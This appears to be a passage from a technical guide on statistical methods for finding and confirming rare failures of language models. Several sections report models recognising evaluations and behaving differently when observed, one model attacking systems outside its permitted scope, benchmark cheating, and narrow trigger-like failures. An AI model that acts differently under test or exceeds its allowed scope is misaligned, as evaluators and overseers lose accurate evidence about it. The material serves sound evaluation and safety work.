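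Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because different models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would imply. Some of the 51 items may be ambiguous, but Kohli found that shared difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained little of the shortfall.

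Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two responses. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the judges checked labels for online shopping, and many of the 21 judge configurations were the same model with different prompts. All three papers use the design-effect formula to calculate the effective number of votes, with judges in place of paraphrases.

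| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine judges from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: ten judges from five open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The most accurate judges had the most correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs from one benchmark, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors of frontier models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. A mixed panel of 11 judges therefore had more effective votes (3.8) than the three frontier judges, but its majority vote was right less often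 (91.5% of the time, against 93.3%).

These figures compare different judges on the same output. A tester who reruns a case needs the correlation between one judge's errors on similar outputs, which is probably higher. In Hossain and colleagues' study, two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

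When judges make correlated errors, a bandit guarantee still applies to what the judges flag, but not to actual failures. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the judges' shared mistakes, and statistical tests that count each item once, however many judges voted on it. A tester can hand-label some of the flagged cases and some of the passed ones from each group of similar cases. For some failures a mechanical check is better, such as searching the output for the actual password.

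### Models and agents that change during the search

A search may take days, and the model behind an online service can change in that time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. One provider replied that it makes changes regularly but would not give details.

Suppose an update raises every case's failure rate from 2% to 8%. Cases that the tester ran only after the update will seem to fail four times as often as those run only before it, although all the cases are equally likely to fail. Elimination methods will also miss the failure if the update breaks a case that the search has already dropped, because the tester won't run that case again.

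Bandit theory has several models of changing arms, including restless bandits, whose arms change whether or not anyone pulls them. Most work on these models tries to minimize regret, and *Fixed-Confidence Best Arm Identification with Decreasing Variance* (2025) notes that finding the best arm under such conditions has had less attention. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) points out that if results can change in any way before they settle, nobody can ever verify that an arm is the best, or even within ε of the best.

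A guarantee is possible if the changes affect all cases equally. In *Best Arm Identification for Bandits with Shifting Means*, Zierahn, Koolen and colleagues (2026) let all the means shift by the same hidden amount Bₜ in each round t, so the gaps between them stay fixed. They prove that Track-and-Stop's test fails here, because it is overconfident if it ignores the shifts and never stops if it allows for arbitrary ones. Any rule that picks cases in a predictable order also fails in the worst case, because the shifts can exactly cancel the differences.

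Their method picks cases at random and divides each result by the probability of having picked that case. For cases a and b, with gaps Δₐ and Δᵦ, the expected difference between the weighted results is

(Bₜ − Δₐ) − (Bₜ − Δᵦ) = Δᵦ − Δₐ,

so the shift cancels. The number of runs needed grows as K(σ² + U²)/Δ²_min × log(1/δ), where K is the number of cases, σ² bounds the noise, U limits the size of the means and Δ_min is the smallest gap. No method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The error guarantee holds even if the gaps change, as long as the same case stays the worst. An update that fixes the worst case and breaks another violates that condition.

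Zierahn and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data, but a tester can use its main idea by running cases in random order. A tester can also rerun a few fixed prompts at intervals to check whether the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs, because even a tiny change to the model can alter how often it gives each one. This detects changes at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that also need only the output text. If the model has changed, the tester should analyse the results from before and after separately, and rerun a sample of the cases that had passed.

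Testing an AI agent can also change the results of later runs. An agent with memory may recall the previous run, and a file that it deletes in one run is missing in the next. Runs of the same case then no longer share a single failure rate, because each result depends on which cases came before. Testers can detect this by running one case at both the start and the end of several sessions. They usually prevent it by clearing the memory and restoring the files before every run. But if users will have an agent that remembers, some failures may appear only after a long history, and resetting hides them. In that case, the tester can treat a whole session as one test case and one evaluation.

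### Models that recognise a test

The ability of a model to recognise that it is being tested is known as evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave differently in tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The chance that a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Among the closed models, the newest in each family did best.

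OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found mentions of being tested in 41.1% of samples of Astra's written reasoning, and in 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had only a few days for testing. OpenAI suggests treating such evaluations much like ones the model saw in training.

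Anthropic looks for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, the level at which awareness seems to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

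Near-duplicate tests make the problem worse. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), explains that it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the set consisted of many variants of three scenarios, and the model had often written that they were tests. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised other variants as tests without saying so. Hundreds of passes on such variants may all have happened because the model recognised the same scenario as a test.

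No rule for choosing test cases can correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model fails a case on 5% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41% of runs as tests, the tester needs about 100 runs instead of 59 for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If it recognises every run as a test, no number of runs will reveal the failure. A safe model and one that misbehaves only outside tests would then give the same results on every case, in any order, so the lower bound of Kaufmann and colleagues on the number of runs needed is infinite, as it is for exact ties.

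But recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which written awareness had a limited effect, and another in which only five of 25 models complied noticeably more or less often when they believed they were being observed. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In simulated security exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked systems outside the permitted scope while often considering that the environment might be fake. The institute could not yet tell whether that belief influenced the attacks. If it did, a search that follows failures would tend to collect unrealistic cases, where the model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake.

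A tester can measure part of the effect by running the same case with and without a sign that it is a test. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that did this. Adding one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. A large difference suggests that behaviour depends on recognising the test, but a small one is less informative because the model may have recognised both versions.

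Test cases drawn from real use are harder for models to recognise as tests, but models still sometimes do. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra had about half as many serious flags as its predecessor, and this comparison barely changed when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model wrote about being tested. That is reassuring about written awareness, but the models may also have recognised tests without saying so. To rule that out, a tester also needs evidence from monitoring real use.

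### Failures behind a narrow trigger

Some failures need an exact combination of conditions, and similar cases give no hint of them. Suppose a scenario has three settings with 20 options each, and the model fails on only one of the 8,000 combinations. If each correct setting produced a visible sign, such as a partial leak, the tester could find the three settings one at a time in at most 60 runs. Without such signs, the search takes about 4,000 runs on average, even if the model fails every time that combination is run.

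Such a trigger causes wrong predictions in a surrogate model that relies on similar cases, but guarantees for unstructured arms still hold. The secret-and-treasure pool from active search is an extreme version of this problem.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model fails. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly prohibited it. A tester with only the second version would have needed 250 runs on average to see one failure. Anthropic warns that differences between models in its own audits may arise partly because researchers missed the version of a setup most likely to cause a failure.

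A tester can't detect an unknown trigger from passes alone, but can use known failures to judge how narrow triggers tend to be. If changing any one detail of a known failure makes it disappear, passes on similar cases are weak evidence. The tester can also plant a trigger in a copy of the model and see whether the search finds it. When triggers are narrow, the most useful clues may come from sources outside the search, such as incident reports or the training data.

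### Checklist

For the last two problems in the table, a clean check is not proof that the problem is absent.

| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs give the same answer | Ask for a long text several times and look for identical outputs |
| Near-duplicate cases | Compare the standard error with and without grouping by request |
| The judge repeats its mistakes | Label some flags and passes by hand in each group of similar cases |
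| The model changes | Rerun a few fixed prompts with nearly balanced outputs at intervals |
| Memory or files carry over | Run the same case at the start and end of several sessions |
| The model recognises tests | Run the same cases with and without a sign that they are tests |
| Narrow triggers | Change one detail at a time in known failures, or plant a trigger |

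## Confirming that a discovered failure is real

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 test cases ten times each, and every case has a 10% chance of failing on each run. Each case has a 0.16% chance of failing five or more times, so the tester should expect one or two cases to do so. These cases seem to fail on at least half of their runs, which is at least five times the true rate, and the search will report one of them as the worst in the pool.

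Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Picking the case with the highest result selects for luck as well as for a high failure rate. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the overstatement is greatest when there are many close competitors, and here all 1,000 cases have the same true failure rate. If ten of the cases really failed on 50% of runs, about six of them would show five or more failures, but the tester couldn't tell them from the one or two others that did so by luck.

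### How a search distorts failure rates

Picking the highest result is only one source of bias. As Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo showed in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019), stopping early also matters. If a tester runs a case until its first failure and then divides one by the number of runs, the average result is

μ log(1/μ)/(1 − μ),

where μ is the true failure rate. For a case that fails 5% of the time, this is 15.8%. An early failure ends the runs before the passes that would have brought the estimate down.

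The rule for dividing runs between cases has the opposite effect. Suppose a tester runs each case once and gives nine more runs only to those that fail. A case with a 20% failure rate has an average observed rate of 5.6%, because the tester sees one pass and stops four times out of five. But if the tester looks only at the cases that got all ten runs, the average is 28%. Shin and colleagues prove that the overall bias can be upward or downward when a search combines these effects, so no simple correction works for every search.

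The same problem affects rankings of models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that the top scores on 14 benchmarks are between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders' score of 79.2% is probably about 0.9 points too high. This error is small because each model attempts 500 tasks. A tester with ten runs per case can be off by 40 points, as in the opening example.

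### Re-running the selected cases

The remedy is to run the selected cases again and estimate their failure rates from the new runs alone. In the opening example, about 13 cases fail four or more times. Running each of them another 50 times takes 650 evaluations, which is 6.5% of the number used in the search. Each should fail about five times in the new runs, whereas a case with a true failure rate of 50% would fail about 25 times.

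The tester should fix the list of suspected failures before starting the new runs. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) recommends this for prompt tuning, where developers try many prompts and report the best score. Its method freezes the shortlist of prompts, then scores them on questions the developers did not use for tuning. A tester can check a failure on a single test case by running the same prompt again, but checking a failure across a topic or general pattern requires new prompts, because the original ones may have failed for unrelated reasons.

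Choosing again among the new results brings back some of the bias. If a tester runs ten cases 100 times each, and every case has a true failure rate of 10%, the highest observed rate will be about 15% on average.

A surrogate model's predictions can have the same bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani and Bastani, 2026) found that evaluating a policy with a fitted model can show gains of around 60% when the true effect is zero. Using separate data to choose and evaluate the policy did not solve the problem.

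### p-values and false discoveries

A tester with many findings also needs to know how many are likely to be false. For each finding, the tester usually starts with a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is nothing to report, for example that the case fails on at most 10% of runs. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For five failures in ten runs, it is 0.0016, which would be strong evidence against the null hypothesis if the tester had run only that case. With 1,000 cases, one or two such results are likely by chance.

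*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the example of an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If 40 of them are true and the system finds them all, a 5% significance threshold will also let through 98 false ones, so 71% of the reported discoveries will be false.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false, with the share counted as zero when nothing is reported. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure of 1995 is the standard way to limit it. With K hypotheses and a target rate α, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/K, and reports the first k findings. For 1,000 cases and a target of 10%, a single finding needs a p-value of at most 0.0001, but if there are 20 findings, each needs only a p-value of at most 0.002.

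The procedure keeps the false discovery rate within its target if the p-values are independent or positively related in a certain way. Under other kinds of dependence, the rate for K cases can be up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K times the target, which is about 7.5 times for 1,000 cases. An adaptive search makes the p-values depend on each other in complicated ways, since one case's results affect how often the tester runs the others.

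### e-values

An e-value is another measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. You can think of it as the money a gambler would have after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a case fails on at most 10% of runs, and the tester suspects a rate of 30%. A failure is three times as likely at 30% as at 10%, so each failure multiplies the e-value by 3. Each pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the case really fails 10% of the time, the expected factor is

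0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1,

so the gambler doesn't gain on average. If the rate really is 30%, the e-value grows by about 17% per run, in the sense that its logarithm rises by 0.154 on average.

This running product accumulates evidence over many runs, provided each new factor comes from new data. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The tester can therefore check it after every run and stop at any time, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value makes a false alarm more likely. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, point out that even a moderate e-value, such as 3, is useful because it can be multiplied by the e-value from a later experiment.

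In the opening example, five failures in ten runs give an e-value of about 69. That is well above the 20 needed for 95% confidence about a single case, but the tester has 1,000 cases.

### The e-BH procedure

Wang and Ramdas adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. The resulting procedure, e-BH, sorts the e-values of the K cases tested from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk), where α is the target false discovery rate, and reports the first k cases as findings. With 1,000 cases and a target of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 10,000, while 20 findings need e-values of at least 500 each. An e-value of 69 is far below both thresholds.

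e-BH keeps the false discovery rate at or below α however the hypotheses depend on each other, and the proof is short. Suppose the procedure reports R findings. Each false one adds 1/R to the share that is false. Since every reported e-value E is at least K/(αR), 1/R is at most αE/K. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values for all the true null hypotheses. Each of these has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected false share is at most α. Dependence doesn't matter because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

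*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the e-BH procedure often has an actual false discovery rate far below the target, so it misses some real findings. A tester who knows how an e-value behaves under the null hypothesis can recover some of these findings by "boosting" the e-value, which means multiplying it by a factor. Wang and Ramdas put this factor at between 1.3 and 10 in simple settings.

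A tester can include the runs from the search in the e-values, but K must then count every case in the pool. Alternatively, the tester can shortlist, say, 50 cases and use only new runs. K is then 50, and the e-value required for a single finding falls from 10,000 to 500. A case that fails 30% of the time needs roughly 60 runs in total to reach 10,000, or roughly 40 new runs to reach 500.

The tester can also divide the new runs adaptively. In *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) give each hypothesis a random score centred on the average growth of its log e-value per run, then test the hypothesis with the highest score. They stop testing a hypothesis once e-BH accepts it as a finding, so the method never withdraws a finding. The limit on false discoveries holds whenever the tester stops.

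### When a language model invents the hypotheses

So far K, the number of hypotheses, has been fixed, but a language model that searches for failures can propose new hypotheses as it goes. It may use the rest of its budget on an early hypothesis that looks promising, or try many more if none does. K then depends on the results, and the proof above fails because it treats K as a constant.

For example, suppose that none of the hypotheses is true and the target is 10%. The tester first tests one hypothesis, whose e-value has a 10% chance of reaching 10. If it does, the tester stops and applies e-BH with K = 1, which reports the finding. If not, the tester tests 99 more and uses K = 100. Each new e-value can have a 0.1% chance of reaching the 1,000 needed, so the chance of a false report at this stage is 9.4%. Overall, the tester makes a false report 18.5% of the time, nearly twice the target.

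*An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) handles hypotheses that arrive one at a time. Each hypothesis gets a weight, and the weights must add up to at most 1. A hypothesis with a smaller weight needs a larger e-value. The tester must choose the weights in advance, which usually means setting an upper limit on the number of hypotheses and weighting them equally. For example, a search with 900 prompts in batches of 30 can test at most 30 hypotheses. If it tests only ten, the required e-values are three times as high as they would have been with a limit of ten.

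### How DISCO works

Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, designed a method that uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. Its name, DISCO, stands for Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes. It looks for patterns of behaviour, such as "the model writes longer recipes in French than in English", instead of single failures. The search repeats these steps:

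1. Choose an earlier hypothesis or invent a new one.
2. If the hypothesis is new, fix its statistical test and baseline before writing any prompts.
3. Have a separate call to a language model write a batch of prompts, run the target model on them and judge the outputs.
4. Calculate a p-value, p, and convert it to an e-value, κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 set in advance. Multiply the hypothesis's running product by this e-value.
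5. Freeze the hypothesis, so that the search never tests it again, if its product has reached a limit e_max or it has had n_max batches.

With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 becomes an e-value of 0.71. If two batches each have a p-value of 0.01, the product of their e-values is 25. When the budget runs out, DISCO applies e-BH at a slightly adjusted target level, with K equal to the number of hypotheses tested.

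A second restriction, on step 1, is that the language model choosing the next hypothesis receives only which of a few ranges, or bins, each product is in, not the exact products or the target's outputs. The simplest version has two bins, below and above e_max. Once the bins are known, the number of hypotheses tested gives no further information about any one product. Madras and colleagues can therefore simulate how large a false hypothesis's product is likely to be, given its bins, and repair the proof.

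### DISCO's two guarantees

The first guarantee applies before the search starts. If e-BH runs at level α, the false discovery rate is at most

αE + K̄P.

Here K̄ is an upper limit on the number of hypotheses, and P is the probability that the product of a false hypothesis reaches e_max within n_max batches. E is the expected product of a false hypothesis that has stayed below e_max, maximized over the number of batches. The first term covers searches in which no false hypothesis reaches e_max, and the second covers the rest.

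For α = 5%, K̄ = 30 and n_max = 3, setting κ to 0.5 and e_max to 200 gives a bound of 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and e_max = 50, the bound is 12%. The tester can compensate by running e-BH at a lower level.

The second guarantee uses the number of hypotheses and batches in the completed search. It limits the expected share of false findings to the target, provided that no false hypothesis reached e_max. In the experiments with real models, the probability that a false hypothesis reached e_max was at most about 3% on average. With a target of 10%, the overall limit is therefore about 13%.

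Both guarantees assume that the search follows the freezing and binning rules and that the p-values of false hypotheses have a known distribution. They also assume that each output depends only on its prompt, which is not true of an agent that remembers earlier runs or a model that changes during the search.

### DISCO's results

The first experiment used artificial data. Each arm was a point in space that gave a 1 on 25% of pulls, or more often if it was near the centre of one of a few hidden "behaviours". DISCO kept the false discovery rate below each of four targets, which ranged from 1% to 20%. So did a version of e-BH with a fixed limit on the number of hypotheses, but DISCO found more of the behaviours. A third method, which reported any arm whose e-value reached 1/α, had false discovery rates above the targets. All three methods missed most of the behaviours, because Madras and colleagues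 had deliberately made them hard to find.

The second experiment had language models search for patterns in other models. Two tasks involved text (recipe length and the use of hedging words), and three involved images (the colour of cats, whether people were right-handed, and completing symmetrical patterns). Each search had 400 to 900 prompts. Nobody knows the full list of true patterns, so the team retested every finding on 100 new prompts and counted it as verified if the p-value was below 0.05. They estimated the false discovery rate separately, from the number of large p-values in these tests.

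They first tried five existing methods that rely on a language model's judgement, from asking the target to describe its own behaviour to running an "investigator agent" that keeps a log of its experiments. Averaged over the tasks, each method's false discovery rate was about 40% or higher. One model, describing its own weaknesses, wrote that it completed dense patterns correctly less than 90% of the time, but it got 99 out of 100 right in the new test.

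The team then let these methods search with half the budget and used the other half to test the findings with e-BH. False discoveries fell sharply, but true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average. Some of this loss must come from halving the search budget rather than from e-BH. The table shows averages per search with a target of 10%.

| Method | Text: reported, verified, false discovery rate | Images: reported, verified, false discovery rate |
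|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 7.5, 4.0, 27% | 8.1, 3.5, 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.2, 3.0, 2% | 2.7, 2.4, 10% |
| e-BH with a fixed limit | 4.7, 4.4, 1% | 4.3, 4.1, 0% |
| DISCO | 7.4, 7.1, 0% | 7.1, 6.9, 1% |
| Report any e-value of at least 10 | 8.4, 7.9, 1% | 6.1, 5.9, 1% |

DISCO found over 60% more verified patterns than e-BH with a fixed limit, and also more than the investigator agent found without any correction. These results combine two versions of DISCO. In one, the model choosing the hypotheses received the exact products and the target's outputs, but this extra information didn't help. On the text tasks, that version found 5.3 verified patterns per search, compared with 8.9 for the version with bins.

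Reporting every hypothesis with an e-value of at least 10 did about as well as DISCO (last row of the table), even though it gives no guarantee about the list as a whole. This makes the benefit of DISCO's correction harder to judge. In these tasks, most of the improvement over the investigator agent seems to come from testing each hypothesis on new prompts during the search. The correction matters more when most hypotheses are false, as in the artificial data, and a search for rare failures is probably closer to that case.

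DISCO did worst on the symmetry task, the only one that measured whether the target's answers were correct. It verified about one pattern per search, compared with 2.3 for the investigator agent, although 41% of the agent's findings there were false. With 400 prompts in batches of 50, DISCO had only eight batches to divide among its hypotheses.

### What a controlled list leaves open

A low false discovery rate means that most of the statistical claims are true, but the description of a pattern may not match what the test measured. In the symmetry task, one hypothesis was that the target did better with vertical midlines than with horizontal or diagonal ones, although every test image had a vertical midline. The judge can also be wrong, and if its errors are consistent, new runs will reproduce them.

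A pattern may also depend on how one model writes prompts. In these experiments, the model that proposed a pattern also wrote the prompts for the second test, so verification shows that the result is repeatable but not that it holds for prompts from real users. Madras and colleagues leave that question to future work. A tester could check whether a pattern depends on the prompt writer by having several people or models write prompts for the same hypothesis. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method that also controls false discoveries. The paper notes that the method depends on its set of prompts and may miss rare failures because it examines typical outputs.

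The false discovery rate also doesn't account for severity. A tendency to draw orange cats counts as much as a tendency to reveal passwords. If ten of 100 findings on a list are false, someone who selects the 12 most alarming could get all ten false ones. The tester should apply e-BH again to the selected findings, keeping the original K in the formula, or test them on new runs.

### When one failure is enough

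Some failures need no further testing to confirm. If the tester finds a customer's real password in a model's output, the failure is real, even if the tester ran a million other cases first. The saved output is enough to hold back a release if the company's rule is that this must never happen.

The tester needs more runs only to learn how often the prompt makes the model leak the password. If the model reveals it in all five of five new runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is above 54%. The tester doesn't need to correct for the size of the search, because the prompt was chosen before those runs. If the model doesn't reveal the password in any of the five, the original leak was still real, but the failure rate could be 1% or 40%.

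## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose a tester runs a model once on each of 1,000 cases, and it passes every time. How much this proves depends on how the tester chose the cases. If they are a random sample of real requests, the result puts an upper limit on how often the model fails. A search algorithm that picks suspicious cases is more likely to find a failure, but if it finds none, the tester may learn very little about the cases it left out. To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to know how likely each case was to be chosen.

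### The limit after N clean runs

As with repeated runs of a single case, N random requests all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ if the model fails on a share p of all requests. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ log(20)/N ≈ 3/N.

After 1,000 clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If many of the requests are near-copies of one another, the limit is higher.

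An upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate is weak for a widely used model. If a model fails once in a million uses, a billion uses produce about 1,000 failures, yet a test of 1,000 runs will show no failures 99.9% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

The limit also applies only to requests like those in the sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on realistic requests. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next response. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that rate would still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages.

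The calculation changes slightly for a fixed pool, where the tester never checks the same case twice. Suppose that one run is enough to show whether a case fails, and that one of 10,000 cases fails. A tester who checks 3,000 of them at random misses the failing case 70% of the time. If D cases fail, the chance of missing them all is about 0.7ᴰ, which is 5.8% for eight cases and 4.0% for nine. If none of the 3,000 checks finds a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that at most eight cases in the pool fail. Ruling out a single failing case with the same confidence takes 9,500 checks.

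### What one run per case can't show

Running each case once measures only the average failure rate, which is the share of cases that can fail multiplied by how often those cases fail. An upper limit of 0.3% is consistent with 0.3% of cases failing every time, or with 30% of cases failing on 1% of runs.

Both models would produce the same number of failures if users sent each request once, but someone who wants a harmful answer can repeat a request. Repetition never works on the first model for 99.7% of requests. On the second, sending any one of the vulnerable 30% of requests 300 times has a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

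Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this difference with 313 harmful requests and five small open models. They ran each request once with the model's randomness switched off, then 10,000 times with it on. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the single run, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 runs. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

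With so many runs, even a very accurate judge can inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flags one output in 10,000 would flag 63% of harmless requests at least once. Olmo's lower share suggests this judge wrongly flags fewer than one output in 10,000, although the judge may misread some models' answers more often than others'.

### When an adaptive search finds nothing

Suppose a pool of 10,000 cases may contain one that fails. The tester's surrogate model gives a 90% chance that any failing case is among 1,000 suspicious ones. The tester checks all 1,000, and they all pass.

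This search had a 10% chance of missing the failing case if the surrogate is right, and a 90% chance if the surrogate is useless and the failing case could be anywhere. For a tester who started with even odds that a failing case existed, the probability that one exists is now 9% if the surrogate is right and 47% if it is useless. The tester can't tell from the 1,000 passes which figure to believe, because the passes are the same either way.

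One way to check the search is to plant failures in the pool and count how many it finds. If it finds 45 out of 50, a search that turns up no real failures is good evidence against failures like the planted ones. It is weaker evidence against other kinds, because the surrogate may assign them a low probability of failure.

The tester can get a limit that doesn't depend on the surrogate only by giving every case a known minimum chance of selection. If 200 of the 1,000 runs go to randomly chosen cases and all of them pass, the share of failing cases is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. The other 800 runs barely lower this limit unless the tester trusts the surrogate.

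### Correcting for the choice of cases

When an adaptive search does find failures, the share of its runs that fail usually overstates the failure rate, because the search is designed to pick cases that are likely to fail. The tester can correct for this if the search picks cases at random with known probabilities. A failure on a case that was ten times as likely to be picked as it would be under uniform sampling then counts about a tenth as much.

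Active testing uses this correction to estimate a model's average performance from a few carefully chosen cases. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, estimate the average as

(1/M) Σ vₘℓₘ, where vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the number of tests, ℓₘ is the result of the m-th test, and qₘ is the probability that the search would pick that case. If all the remaining cases were equally likely to be picked, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight vₘ is 1. A case picked with twice that probability has a weight of about a half, as long as the tests cover only a small part of the pool. The estimate is correct on average even if the surrogate is bad, provided every remaining case has some chance of being picked.

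Earlier versions of active testing retrained the surrogate as new labels came in, which takes too much compute with large language models. Berrada and colleagues instead use a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt as the surrogate, and never update it. The surrogate can also be smaller than the model under test. In experiments on four text-classification tasks with up to 400 labels, the estimation error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling.

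The method did badly on one combination of model and task, where a strong surrogate selected many examples with wrong labels. Of the 45 examples where the tested model's answers disagreed most with the labels, 75% were mislabelled. ProEval's search for failures had a similar problem with broken questions.

The experiments also used a graded loss, so every label gave some information about performance. With rare pass-or-fail failures, all the results may be zero, and then the weighted average and the error estimate from resampling the results are zero too. The selection probabilities still give an upper limit on the failure rate. If every case always has at least a fifth of the chance of selection it would have under uniform sampling, the limit after N runs without a failure is five times 3/N, or 1.5% for 1,000 runs.

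### Importance sampling

Some failures are so rare that even thousands of runs of the right test case won't show them. Importance sampling deals with this by drawing outputs from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives output x, and q(x) the probability that the altered one does. If h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the original model's failure rate is the average of

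[p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

over outputs from the altered model.

For example, suppose the original model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" once in 10,000 runs. Half of the answers that begin this way are harmful and all other answers are harmless, so the failure rate is 1 in 20,000. The tester alters the model so that it begins with "Sure" half the time and otherwise behaves as before. About 250 of 1,000 outputs are now harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005, which matches the original model's true rate, and the standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need nearly seven million runs for the same precision.

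Angell and colleagues alter the model by steering its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They take the average difference between its activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add a multiple of it to the model's activations as it writes. To keep the altered model close to the original, they can mix the two models' word probabilities or return to the original after the first few words. They choose these settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

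The estimates matched those from direct sampling but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many outputs. For example, 500 outputs were enough to estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. However, the comparison left out requests that never failed in 10,000 direct runs, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures.

The researchers also had another language model reword each request 25 times. Small changes in wording often changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Even with a precise estimate for one prompt, an evaluator may therefore know little about the failure rates of similar prompts.

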